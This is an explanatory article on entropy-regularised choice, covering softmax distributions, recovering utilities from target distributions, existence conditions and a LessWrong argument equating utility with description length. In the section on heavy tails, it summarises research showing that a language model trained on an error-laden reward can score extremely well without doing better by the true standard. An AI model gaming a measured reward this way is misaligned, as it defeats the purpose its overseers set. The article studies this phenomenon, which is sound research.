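# Recovering a utility function from a target distribution over states under entropy-regularised choice

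## The two problems: predicting choices from utilities and utilities from choices

Entropy-regularised choice is a model of decision-making in which a chooser weighs how good the possible outcomes are against a penalty for departing from a default pattern of behaviour. Such a chooser spreads its choices across outcomes, taking better ones more often than it would by default and worse ones less often. Given the default, the size of the penalty and the utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, one can calculate how often each outcome will occur. One can also start from the frequencies that a chooser shows, or that somebody wants it to show, and solve for a utility function that would produce them. Economists have used this kind of reasoning to infer what commuters care about, biologists to study animal behaviour, and machine-learning researchers to train language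 models.

### Expected utility

A *state*, written s, is one of a set of mutually exclusive outcomes, and u(s) is its utility. (Decision theorists often keep the word "state" for things outside the chooser's control, such as the weather. Here those count as circumstances, and the probabilities that a chooser gives to them are its *beliefs*.) If an option leads to the various states with probabilities p(s), its expected utility is the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

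EU(p) = Σ p(s) u(s)

The sum runs over all states. Expected utility theory has a one-line rule, which is to choose the option with the highest expected utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with free hands has utility 10, staying dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, and getting wet has utility 0. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain, while leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes keep the same order, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 4.4, so the walker should leave it. A choice under uncertainty can therefore depend on the sizes of the gaps between utilities as well as their order.

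The zero point and unit of a utility scale are conventions, much as they are for a thermometer. Suppose we multiply every utility by a positive number a and then add a constant b. Because the probabilities in any option add up to one, its expected utility changes from EU to a × EU + b, so the ranking of the options stays the same. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities also stay the same. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller gives a holiday in Amsterdam utility 0, Bangkok 3/4 and Cardiff 1. The numbers 1, 4 and 5 would describe the same traveller equally well, since Bangkok's utility is still three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

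Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves choices unchanged only if the chooser maximises expected utility alone. If the chooser also weighs a penalty against expected utility, adding a constant to every utility still changes nothing, but doubling every utility halves the penalty's relative weight and so shifts the choices.

### Entropy, the prior and the penalty

To state the penalty we need a measure of how spread out a distribution is. *Entropy* is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability:

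H(p) = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

With natural logarithms and three states, a chooser who always ends up in the same state has entropy 0. One who ends up in each state a third of the time has the maximum entropy, log 3, or about 1.099. Probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 give about 1.030, which is close to the maximum because the distribution is only mildly uneven.

The *prior*, p0(s), is the default distribution over states that the chooser would produce with nothing at stake. A commuter who does not mind how she gets to work may still take the bus on most days because the stop is outside her door. Her prior then puts most of its probability on the bus. This prior is unrelated to her beliefs about traffic or weather, although some literatures also call such beliefs a "prior".

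*Relative entropy*, also known as the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, measures how far a distribution p departs from the prior:

KL(p||p0) = Σ p(s) log( p(s) / p0(s) )

Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives most of the standard results about softmax distributions from little more than these two properties. Swapping p and p0 generally changes the relative entropy, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. When the prior is uniform over n states, relative entropy equals log n − H(p). For the probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, this is 1.099 − 1.030, or about 0.069. With a uniform prior, penalising relative entropy is therefore equivalent to rewarding entropy, and entropy-regularised choice is named after this special case.

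The chooser picks the distribution p that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

Σ p(s) u(s) − (1/β) KL(p||p0)

The *inverse temperature* β is a positive number that sets the weight of utility against the penalty. The chooser stays near its default when β is small and departs further from it to gain utility as β grows. The name comes from physics, where heat spreads a system over more of its possible states. Notation varies between papers, which causes mistakes. Dymetman, for example, writes β for the weight on the penalty, which is 1/β here.

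Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, interpret the penalty for departing from the default as the effort of working out what to do. An antelope that compared every possible escape route would be eaten before it had finished. They require the penalty for moving from one state of information to a more specific one to depend only on the probability of the change, to add up over successive steps, and to be larger for less probable changes. Because the probabilities of successive steps multiply while their penalties add, the penalty must be logarithmic in probability. From there Ortega and Braun derive the relative-entropy penalty. The argument relies on the premise that only probability affects the penalty, but one can imagine improbable actions that take no effort.

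### Forward and inverse

The *forward problem* takes the utility function u, the prior p0 and the inverse temperature β as given and asks for the distribution p that the chooser will produce. (The answer is a softmax distribution, in which each state's prior probability gets multiplied by exp(β u(s)) and the results rescaled to add to one.)

In the *inverse problem* the distribution is the given. We start from a *target distribution* p(s), together with p0 and β, and look for a utility function under which a chooser would produce exactly p. (The answer involves the logarithm of p(s)/p0(s).)

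A small example will serve for both. There are three states, A, B and C, and the target distribution is

p(A) = 0.2, p(B) = 0.3, p(C) = 0.5.

Which utilities would lead a chooser to this distribution? C may be frequent only because the default already favoured it, so its frequency doesn't show that it is the best state. Nor does it show that C is two and a half times as good as A, because a ratio of probabilities is not a ratio of utilities.

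People usually recover utilities from known choice frequencies to predict what will happen when the situation changes. In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden forecast how many people would use BART, a rail system around San Francisco that was still under construction and so could not appear in any record of past choices. As McFadden recounted in ACCESS Magazine, his team surveyed individual travellers and inferred from their existing trips how they weighed the features of each way of travelling, which is the inverse problem. The team then used the result to predict how travellers would respond to the new trains, which is the forward problem. The official forecast predicted that BART would carry about 15 percent of work trips. McFadden's models predicted 6.3 percent, and the figure in 1975 was 6.2 percent. He added that the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, because it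 had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would stay on the buses. Since errors in the recovered utilities can cancel, a good forecast is weaker evidence for those utilities than it appears.

### Why a plain maximiser gives so little away

Without the penalty, the chooser maximises expected utility alone. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so putting all the probability on the best state is optimal. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, make the same point geometrically: expected utility is linear in the probabilities, so it is always maximised at some corner of the space of distributions, where one option has probability one.

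If a chooser always takes an option with the highest utility, its choices are easy to predict from its utilities but reveal almost nothing about them. The chooser takes C whether A, B and C have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 1,000. An observer who sees it take C a million times in a row learns only that no other option was better, and learns nothing about the margin. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, conclude that "very little can be said about the underlying reward" of such a chooser (reward is the usual word for utility in machine learning). A constant reward fits any behaviour, since an indifferent chooser could happen to pick anything. So does a reward that is any positive number for the action taken and zero for every other action.

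If C were removed from the menu, the observer could see whether the chooser prefers B to A. Repeating this over many menus gives a ranking of the options, but not the size of the utility gaps between them. The classical remedy, due to Frank Ramsey and later to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is to offer lotteries. The traveller's utility for Bangkok is 3/4 because the traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The observer can infer the gaps from such choices, but somebody has to design the gambles and offer them to the chooser, since a record of ordinary behaviour seldom contains the right ones.

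Entropy-regularised choice offers another way to measure the gaps between utilities, because their size affects how often each option is chosen. If C is only slightly better than B, the chooser's split between them will stay close to the default split, and if C is far better, B will be rare. Recovering the gaps from these frequencies requires the right model of the chooser. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that different reward functions can account for the same behaviour, and that researchers deal with the ambiguity by imposing a model that ties behaviour to reward. Ortega, Braun and colleagues go further and point out that for any behaviour one can construct some objective that it optimises. Finding a utility function that fits is therefore uninformative unless the form of the penalty, the prior and β are specified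 first, and any error in those assumptions will distort the recovered utilities.

### One formula, several origins

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) names the softmax rule after Luce, McFadden and Boltzmann, three of its many originators. In statistical mechanics, the Boltzmann distribution gives the probability of each energy state of a physical system at a fixed temperature, and Josiah Willard Gibbs was already using relative entropy in 1902, according to *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008). The psychologists Louis Thurstone and Duncan Luce built probabilistic models of choice in 1927 and 1959 respectively, and McFadden gave the resulting formula, the logit, a basis in economic theory in 1974. Control theorists worked on both problems. Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether one could recover a controller's cost function by watching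 it act optimally. In the 2000s, Emanuel Todorov and Hilbert Kappen independently developed methods in which the cost of control is the relative entropy between how a system moves under control and how it moves when left alone, as *On Entropy Regularized Path Integral Control for Trajectory Optimization* describes the framework. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell addressed the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000, and Brian Ziebart added entropy to it later that decade. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) identifies the field's softmax rule with McFadden's logit. According to Dymetman, researchers who fine-tune language models then largely rediscovered the same results.

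### Observed and designed targets

The distribution (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) could record how often a chooser picked each state, or it could specify how often a chooser should pick each one. The algebra of the inverse problem is the same in both cases, but the recovered utility function means something different.

An *observed* target is evidence about a chooser who already exists. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the examples of a labour economist who watches workers pick between job offers and a health researcher who wants to know how physicians trade risk against benefit. The utility recovered from an observed target can be wrong if the sample is small, since with 100 recorded choices a true frequency of 0.2 will often show up as 0.16 or 0.24. It can also be wrong if the model doesn't describe the chooser accurately. People violate expected utility theory in many real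 situations, and adding an entropy term may not repair the fit.

The meaning of the recovered utility also depends on whose choices the tally records. The Nobel Prize website's background paper (2018) on McFadden's award contrasts two readings of the same probabilities. On the psychologists' reading, one person's choices are random in themselves, and the recovered utility is that person's. McFadden instead supposed that each individual takes the best option, and that the apparent randomness comes from tastes the analyst cannot see. Frequencies of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 are then shares of a population, and the recovered utility describes only the tastes shared by people with the same recorded characteristics, so it may not match any individual's utility function.

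A *designed* target is a specification, so it can be unwise but not false. A designer wants a system that produces A a fifth of the time, B three tenths and C half the time, and looks for a utility function that gives those frequencies. The designer needs only one that works, and has no reason to care whether others would work too. Dymetman cites Khalifa and colleagues, who in 2021 framed the fine-tuning of a language model as moving it towards a chosen target distribution. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, draws the same distinction in the theory of softmax choice. Luce used his axioms to model how people choose, whereas Pitis uses closely related ones to prescribe how an artificial agent should choose.

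Like the target, the prior and the inverse temperature have a different status in each problem. A designer chooses them or knows them as properties of the system before training. For an observer they are further facts about the chooser, and often nobody has measured them. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, for example, uses a model that takes an animal's reward in each state and subtracts the relative entropy between the animal's actual movements and its "passive dynamics", meaning how its state would change without any control. Recovering the reward therefore requires an account of how the animal would move if it had no goal.

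## From a utility function to a softmax distribution

In the forward problem, the chooser picks the distribution p that maximises

J(p) = Σ p(s) u(s) − (1/β) KL(p||p0)

and the answer is the softmax distribution

p*(s) = p0(s) exp(β u(s)) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(s) exp(β u(s)).

The *partition function* Z makes the probabilities add to one. We can derive the softmax formula using calculus, or start from the formula and use an algebraic identity to show that no other distribution does as well.

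### Solving with a Lagrange multiplier

Suppose that there are finitely many states and that the prior gives each of them a positive probability. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, write out the standard derivation for this case. Because the probabilities must add to one, the chooser can raise one only by lowering others. Lagrange's method deals with the constraint by charging a price λ for each unit of probability. At the best distribution, no small change to any single probability is worth making at that price:

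u(s) − (1/β) [log(p(s)/p0(s)) + 1] − λ = 0 for every state s.

The first term is the utility gained by putting slightly more probability on s, and the second is the resulting increase in the penalty. Rearranging gives

log(p(s)/p0(s)) = β u(s) − βλ − 1

and taking exponentials gives

p(s) = p0(s) exp(β u(s)) × exp(−βλ − 1).

The last factor is the same for every state. Since the probabilities add to one, it must equal 1/Z, and the softmax formula follows.

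So far we know only that J is flat at p*. Relative entropy is strictly convex in p, meaning that the relative entropy of a mixture of two different distributions is lower than the weighted average of their relative entropies. J is therefore strictly concave, so p* is its only maximum.

The peak also has to lie in the interior, where every state has some probability. It does, because log(p(s)/p0(s)) falls without limit as p(s) approaches zero. Moving a small enough amount of probability onto a state that has none always reduces the penalty by more than it lowers expected utility, however bad the state is. A softmax chooser therefore picks every state with positive default probability some of the time.

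If a state s is outside the repertoire, so that p0(s) = 0, putting any positive probability on it makes the penalty infinite. The chooser therefore avoids s at every β, however high its utility. In *Empirical Risk Minimization with Relative Entropy Regularization*, Perlaza, Bisson and colleagues (2022) prove more generally that whenever a solution exists, it gives probability zero to exactly the same events as the prior.

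### The same answer from an identity

Dymetman reaches the result without calculus. Taking logarithms in the softmax formula and solving for utility gives

u(s) = (1/β) log Z + (1/β) log(p*(s)/p0(s)).

Now substitute this into J(p). The terms in p0 cancel, which leaves

J(p) = (1/β) log Z − (1/β) KL(p||p*).

On the right-hand side, p appears only in the relative entropy between p and p*. That quantity is never negative and is zero only when p = p*, so p* is the only maximiser. Probabilists call this result the Gibbs variational principle.

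The identity also shows that choosing any other distribution p lowers the objective by (1/β) KL(p||p*). In the three-state example, let the utilities of A, B and C be 0, ln 1.5 and ln 2.5, or about 0, 0.405 and 0.916, with a uniform prior and β = 1. The exponentials of the utilities are 1, 1.5 and 2.5. Multiplying each by its prior probability of 1/3 and dividing by the sum of the products, Z = 5/3, gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The table compares this distribution with two alternatives.

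| Distribution over A, B, C | Expected utility | KL(p\|\|p0) | J(p) | Shortfall, KL(p\|\|p*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.441 | 0 | 0.441 | 0.070 |
| Softmax (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.580 | 0.069 | 0.511 | 0 |
| Always C (0, 0, 1) | 0.916 | 1.099 | −0.182 | 0.693 |

Always choosing C gives the highest expected utility but the lowest total. Friedrich (2025) notes in *The geometry of moral decision making* that the relative entropy of choosing a state with certainty is minus the logarithm of that state's prior probability. Here it is ln 3, or 1.099, which is more than the utility of C.

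With a uniform prior over n states, the penalty turns into the entropy bonus described earlier, and the objective becomes

J(p) = Σ p(s) u(s) + (1/β) H(p) − (1/β) log n.

The last term doesn't depend on p. Papers that start from the entropy bonus usually leave out it and the factor 1/n in Z, so in the example their Z would be 5 instead of 5/3. These omissions don't change the chosen distribution, but they raise the maximum of the objective by (1/β) log n.

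When the prior is not uniform, it is often easier to work with the odds between two states:

p*(s)/p*(t) = [p0(s)/p0(t)] × exp(β (u(s) − u(t))).

Zhu and colleagues use this form to model a person who accepts or rejects edits proposed by an AI assistant. In their model, the log-odds of acceptance are the default log-odds plus β times the improvement the edit would bring. The default shifts towards rejection as the edit gets larger, because large changes are harder to check. Suppose the default odds are 4 to 1 against accepting a large edit, and β = 1. The person will accept it half the time only if it improves the work by ln 4, or about 1.39. They will usually reject a smaller improvement, even though they would be better off with the edit.

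### Small and large β

Doubling β in the three-state example squares the exponentials, which become 1, 2.25 and 6.25. Dividing by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.105, 0.237 and 0.658. Expected utility rises from 0.580 to 0.699, and the relative entropy from 0.069 to 0.245.

As β approaches 0, every factor exp(β u(s)) approaches 1 and the chooser returns to its default. As β increases, the odds of the best state over any worse one grow exponentially, and on a finite set the best state has all the probability in the limit. If several states tie for best, Perlaza and colleagues show that they share the probability in proportion to their priors. Two tied states with priors of 0.6 and 0.2 would end up with probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. A plain maximiser could choose either state, so maximisation alone does not determine these probabilities.

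Between these extremes, expected utility rises with β. The first derivative of log Z with respect to β is the expected utility under p*, and the second derivative is the variance of utility under p*. Expected utility therefore rises at a rate equal to that variance, about 0.133 in the example at β = 1. This rate is zero only if all the states in the chooser's repertoire have equal utility.

### The value of the choice problem

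At p = p* the relative entropy in the identity vanishes, so the highest attainable value of J is

V = (1/β) log Z.

In the example, V is 0.511 at β = 1 and 0.576 at β = 2. Both values are lower than the corresponding expected utility because V subtracts the penalty. Ortega and Braun interpret V as a certainty equivalent. If all three states had utility 0.511, the chooser would stay at its default, incur no penalty and receive 0.511 for sure. At β = 1, it is therefore indifferent between that situation and the original problem.

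As β approaches 0, V approaches the average utility under the prior, 0.441 in the example. As β grows, V approaches the utility of the best state, 0.916. This convergence can be slow if the best state has a low prior probability. Since Z is at least as large as the best state's term in the sum, V falls short of the maximum utility by at most (1/β) log(1/p0(best)). If the prior probability of the best state is one in a million, the logarithm is 13.8, and β has to reach about 138 before this bound guarantees that V is within 0.1 of the maximum.

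### The penalty as a cost of processing information

Ortega and Braun's requirements for the cost of effort, which make the penalty logarithmic, take the form of three axioms. Let ρ(A|B) be the cost of narrowing things down from "B holds" to "A and B both hold". Then:

- The cost depends only on the conditional probability, so that ρ(A|B) = f(p(A|B)) for some function f.
- Costs add up over successive steps: ρ(A and B|C) = ρ(A|C) + ρ(B|A and C).
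- Less probable changes cost more.

The first two axioms together require that f(xy) = f(x) + f(y). The only decreasing functions with this property are negative multiples of the logarithm, so f(x) = −(1/β) log x for some positive β. Singling out one of eight equally likely options therefore has the same total f as halving the set of options three times, since f(1/8) = 3f(1/2) and f(1/2) = (1/β) log 2.

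The physical model for this is a single gas molecule in a box. Compressing it at constant temperature into a fraction p of the box takes work proportional to −log p. Ortega and Braun argue that setting a coin, a door or a train to a chosen position follows the same law, though the conversion rate between information and energy differs for each device.

If the chooser settles on s for certain, the axioms give a cost of −(1/β) log p0(s), which matches the penalty in J exactly. The axioms therefore account for the logarithm, but for a choice that remains random, Ortega and Braun need a separate assumption about how utility enters. They describe the default behaviour by assigning each state a "cost potential", which is lower for more probable states, and they assume that utility lowers a state's potential by u(s). The softmax formula follows directly, and J is the quantity that this distribution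 maximises.

The axioms rule out some plausible choosers. The first axiom makes cost depend on probability alone and requires a single β for all changes, although in Ortega and Braun's comparison a train takes more energy per unit of information than a coin. (For sequential decisions, they let β differ from step to step.) Additivity rules out both a fixed cost for starting to think and any saving from taking two steps together.

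Finding the best trade-off between utility and effort looks harder than finding the best state, which is puzzling if the chooser has limited resources. Ortega and Braun answer that the chooser draws options at random until its resources run out and keeps the best one it has seen, without solving the trade-off problem. An observer then describes the result with a probability distribution. They prove that, on a finite set, the best of m draws and a softmax choice with β = m become exponentially close as m grows.

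This is weaker support than it may seem, because both distributions converge on the best state anyway. They can differ considerably when m is small. With two draws from a uniform prior, the better draw is A, B or C with probability 1/9, 1/3 or 5/9 respectively. These probabilities depend only on the ranking of the states, however much better C is than B, whereas softmax probabilities depend on the gaps in utility. Random search is a reason to treat β as a rough measure of effort, but it doesn't produce the softmax formula.

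Relative entropy can also be justified without appealing to effort. In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) consider a chooser who faces two unrelated problems, such as what to eat for breakfast and which train to take, with independent defaults and additive utilities. Their separability axiom requires the two choices to be independent under the best joint behaviour too. A chooser would violate this axiom if deciding on breakfast left it too tired to compare trains. They show that, among penalties of the form Σ p0(s) φ(p(s)/p0(s)) with φ convex, only multiples of relative entropy satisfy the axiom.

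Friedrich interprets the penalty morally. The default represents norms about how to act, utility represents the consequences of acting, and β represents how far consequences may override the norms. In legal applications, Friedrich leaves it to a legislature or court to set β. The mathematics is unchanged, but departures from the default are now penalised because they are objectionable rather than because they take effort.

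### When a solution exists

With finitely many states the softmax distribution always exists. With infinitely many, Z is an infinite sum and may not converge.

If utility has an upper bound, Z cannot exceed exp(β × the bound), so a solution exists for every β, even when no state maximises utility. For example, suppose the states are the whole numbers n = 1, 2, 3, ... and u(n) = 1 − 1/n. Each state is worse than the next, so none is best, but the softmax distribution is well defined for any prior.

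This guarantee requires the prior to be a probability distribution. Perlaza and colleagues also consider "equal preferences" over an infinite list of states. No probability distribution can represent these, because equal probabilities on infinitely many states cannot add to one. One can still maximise expected utility plus (1/β) H(p), but a solution exists only if the sum of exp(β u(n)) converges. If utility is constant, the sum diverges, and the chooser can always gain entropy by spreading probability over more states. If u(n) = −log n, the sum is Σ n^(−β), which converges only if β > 1.

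Now let utility grow without limit, with u(n) = n, and take a geometric prior in which each state is r times as probable as the one before: p0(n) = (1 − r) r^(n−1). The terms of Z are proportional to (r exp(β))^n, so the sum converges only if r exp(β) is less than 1, or in other words if

β < ln(1/r).

Below this threshold, the softmax distribution is also geometric, with the larger ratio r exp(β). For r = 1/2 the threshold is ln 2, or about 0.693. The average state is 2 under the prior, about 5.7 at β = 0.5 and about 318 at β = 0.69.

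To see what goes wrong above the threshold, suppose that the chooser settles on state n for certain. It receives n in utility and pays a penalty of −(1/β) log p0(n), which for r = 1/2 is n ln 2 / β. The net gain is

n (1 − (ln 2)/β).

If β is above ln 2, the bracket is positive and the chooser can reach any total by picking a large enough n, so no distribution is best. At β = ln 2 the bracket is zero, but spreading probability evenly over the first N states still gains (1/β) log N, which also grows without bound. This agrees with the general result in *Average optimality for risk-sensitive control with general state space* (2007) that if utility is bounded above or below, the supremum of J is (1/β) log Z, even when that is infinite.

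With a prior that falls as 1/n², Z diverges for every positive β, because its terms are proportional to exp(βn)/n² and an exponential eventually outgrows any power of n. Putting all the probability on state n gives utility n with a penalty of only about (2/β) log n, plus a constant, so the objective grows without bound as n increases.

For p* to attain the maximum, both Z and the expected utility under p* must be finite. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (Buhai, 2026) adds the second condition in a problem where a planner reshapes the distribution of job opportunities under the same kind of penalty. Take a prior proportional to exp(−n)/n², with u(n) = n and β = 1. Z is finite and p* is proportional to 1/n², but the expected utility and the relative entropy of p* are both infinite, so J(p*) is undefined (infinity minus infinity). The chooser can get arbitrarily close to log Z by cutting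 p* off at a large enough n, but no distribution reaches it.

### Heavy tails

Above its threshold, the geometric prior lets the chooser gain without limit, but only by moving ever further from its default. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that some priors allow unlimited gains with almost no movement. The result concerns priors under which utility is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of utility exceeding x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every t > 0. Under such a prior, Z is infinite for every positive β. The paper proves that if average utility under the prior is also finite, then for any target M and any ε > 0, some distribution has expected utility above M and relative entropy below ε.

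The proof raises the total probability of utilities above a high threshold t to c/t, where c is a constant. Each of those utilities exceeds t, so expected utility rises by roughly c or more. The relative entropy is at most about (c/t) log(1/q), where q is the prior probability of exceeding t. In a heavy-tailed distribution, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the relative entropy shrinks to zero as t rises. Since c can be any number, the gain in expected utility has no limit.

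For example, with u(n) = n again and a prior proportional to 1/n³, the average utility under the prior is about 1.4, and states beyond one million have a total probability of less than one in a trillion. (The 1/n² prior wouldn't work here because its average utility is already infinite.) Raising that total probability to one in ten thousand increases expected utility to about 201, at a relative entropy of about 0.0018. If states beyond one billion instead get a total probability of one in a million, expected utility is about 2,000 and relative entropy is about 0.00003. Even with β as low as 0.001, which multiplies relative entropy by 1,000, the penalty for the second change is only about 0.03.

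For light-tailed utility, Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite result, that a limit on relative entropy also limits expected utility, which returns to its default level as the relative entropy goes to zero. The variational identity explains why expected utility is limited. Because J(p) never exceeds (1/β) log Z, expected utility is at most (1/β)(KL(p||p0) + log Z) for any β at which Z is finite. For the geometric prior with r = 1/2, setting β = 0.5 shows that expected utility is at most 5.1 when relative entropy is at most 1. A cap on relative entropy therefore limits expected utility for this prior even though a weak penalty does not, while for a heavy-tailed prior neither does.

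Kwa and colleagues were concerned with training language models on a measured reward that contains errors. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a system can score extremely well while staying close to its default and doing no better by the true standard. They point out that many other families of distributions also score highly, so a learning process need not end up at a distribution of this kind.

Any list of states that a designer can write down is finite, so in practice a softmax distribution always exists, but it may depend almost entirely on where the list ends. For example, if the 1/n² prior is cut off at n = 1,000 and β = 0.1, the average state is about 4.6 under the default and about 990 under the softmax distribution. If the list runs to 10,000, the default average rises only to about 6, while the softmax average rises to about 9,990.

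## Why a chooser without the entropy term does not reproduce the target

*Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes viewing a utility function as a target distribution, which makes maximising expected utility equivalent to minimising cross-entropy. The equivalence is correct, but a maximiser of expected utility will not generally make the world resemble the target, since given the target (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), for example, it will choose C every time.

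### Utility as description length

The equivalence comes from coding theory. Morse code gives the common letter E one symbol and the rare letter Q four. The code with the shortest average length for a distribution p uses −log₂ p(s) bits for state s, so a state with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a state with probability 1/8 takes three.

johnswentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, showed how to turn any utility function on a finite set of states into such a code. (The name is the LessWrong handle of the researcher John Wentworth.) Pick any positive number α and define

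p(s) = exp(α u(s)) / Σ exp(α u(t)), where the sum runs over all states t.

These probabilities add to one, and log p(s) equals α u(s) minus a constant. This change of scale does not affect a plain maximiser's choices, so maximising expected utility leads to the same choices as maximising the expected value of log p(s), which means minimising the expected number of bits needed to describe the outcome. In the post's example, someone who turns a pile of lumber into a house moves the world into a state with a short description in a code designed for worlds with houses.

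The construction works for every α, so one utility function corresponds to a whole family of distributions. With the utilities of the running example, α = 1 gives (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and α = 2 gives about (0.105, 0.237, 0.658). A plain maximiser always chooses the third state, whatever the value of α, so it matches none of these distributions.

### Cross-entropy and relative entropy

Let p be the target and q the distribution that the chooser actually produces. The expected description length is the *cross-entropy*, which splits into two parts:

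−Σ q(s) log p(s) = H(q) + KL(q||p)

The relative entropy is smallest when q equals p. The entropy is smallest when q puts all its probability on one state, so minimising the sum favours a q that is concentrated as well as close to p. The table shows the result for the target (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), using natural logarithms.

| Distribution produced, q | Expected log target probability | Entropy H(q) | Sum of the two, −KL(q\|\|p) |
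|---|---|---|---|
| Always C | −0.693 | 0 | −0.693 |
| Matching (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | −1.030 | 1.030 | 0 |
| Even split (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | −1.169 | 1.099 | −0.070 |

Always choosing C scores ln 0.5, or −0.693, while matching the target scores −1.030. Moving from matching to always choosing C raises the relative entropy by 0.693 but lowers the entropy by 1.030, so the expected description length falls.

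An anonymous commenter on the post objected that if the chooser can impose any distribution, the split into two parts is misleading, because "it's all about the entropy term". johnswentworth replied that relative entropy still determines which state the chooser picks. Each state, if chosen with certainty, has entropy 0, while the relative entropy is 1.609 for A, 1.204 for B and 0.693 for C. The reply is correct, but it explains only why the chooser picks C instead of A or B.

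Adding H(q) to the expected log target probability cancels the entropy term and makes matching the target optimal, as the last column shows. Halving the weight on H(q) makes the best distribution (0.105, 0.237, 0.658), which is too concentrated, and doubling it gives about (0.263, 0.322, 0.415), which is too even. If the utilities are on another scale, so that the target is proportional to exp(α u(s)), the right weight is 1/α. This is the softmax chooser with a uniform prior and β = α.

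Machine learning may be one source of the confusion, because minimising cross-entropy there does make the model match the data. As *Entropy, Information, Cross-Entropy, and ML as Minimal Description Length* explains, relative entropy is cross-entropy minus the entropy of the data. A model in training cannot change the data, so that entropy is constant and the same predictions minimise both quantities. A chooser, by contrast, has a fixed target and controls the distribution from which the outcomes come. If (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) were the data, a model that predicted C with certainty would have infinite cross-entropy, since it would give probability zero to A and B, which together occur half the time.

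The two objectives lead a chooser to nearly the same distribution if the target is sharp. With a target of (0.001, 0.001, 0.998), always choosing C has a relative entropy of 0.002 to the target. The two objectives also rank options identically if every available option has the same entropy, and johnswentworth argues that one can always arrange for this.

### Holding entropy fixed

In some physical settings, the chooser cannot reduce entropy below a certain limit. Suppose noise outside its control keeps the entropy of the outcome at 1.030 or above, but the chooser is otherwise free. Its cross-entropy is then at least 1.030, and it reaches that value only by matching the target, (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). Matching is optimal here because the limit happens to equal the target's entropy. If the limit were 0.854, the best distribution would be (0.105, 0.237, 0.658).

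For other settings, johnswentworth proposes adding variables to the description of the world. Suppose the chooser can decide an outcome either by flipping a coin or by rolling a die, which has more entropy. We can imagine that both the flip and the roll always happen, include both results in the description, and let the chooser decide only which one sets the outcome. The total entropy is then ln 2 + ln 6 = ln 12 in either case. In the enlarged target, the added results are uniform and unrelated to the outcome, so it encodes no preference about them.

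For example, suppose the coin produces outcome 1 or 2 and the die produces an outcome from 1 to 6. Suppose also that the target gives probability 1/4 to each of outcomes 1 and 2, and 1/8 to each of the other four.

| Device | Cross-entropy | Entropy of outcome | Relative entropy, outcome only | Relative entropy, enlarged description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | 1.386 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
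| Die | 1.848 | 1.792 | 0.057 | 1.848 |

The die comes much closer to the target distribution of outcomes, but the coin has the higher expected utility. Once the description is enlarged, the coin also ranks higher by relative entropy. The chooser still flips the coin, so the distribution of outcomes is as far from the original target as before.

The last column equals the cross-entropy because no choice can produce the enlarged target. Under that target the outcome is independent of the flip and the roll, but in fact one of them determines it. The trick therefore makes it true again that an expected-utility maximiser minimises a relative entropy, but it doesn't make the chooser match the original target, because it changes only the distribution being compared, not the chooser's behaviour.

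Edouard Harris, another commenter, wrote a formal version in which the added variable is independent of the original outcome. The entropies of independent variables add, so the total stays constant only if the added variable loses exactly as much entropy as the outcome gains. This happens if the added variable is the result of whichever device the chooser didn't use.

### Unbounded utilities

In the comments on the same post, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how description lengths could represent unbounded utilities. No description is shorter than zero bits, so there must be a best state, but somebody who wants as many paperclips as possible has no best state. Rohin Shah replied that a world with room for more paperclips is also bigger, so describing it takes more bits before anybody improves it, which leaves more room for compression.

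johnswentworth answered that the problem disappears on finite sets, and that one can treat an infinite set as the limit of finite ones. For instance, suppose that at most n paperclips can exist and that each extra one shortens the description by one bit. A world with x paperclips then takes about n + 1 − x bits. If n is 10, ten paperclips take about 1 bit and none take about 11. If n is 1,000, ten paperclips take about 991 bits and none take about 1,001. Every length grows without limit as n rises, but the difference between any two stays the same. He therefore proposes to subtract the part that all states share and keep the differences.

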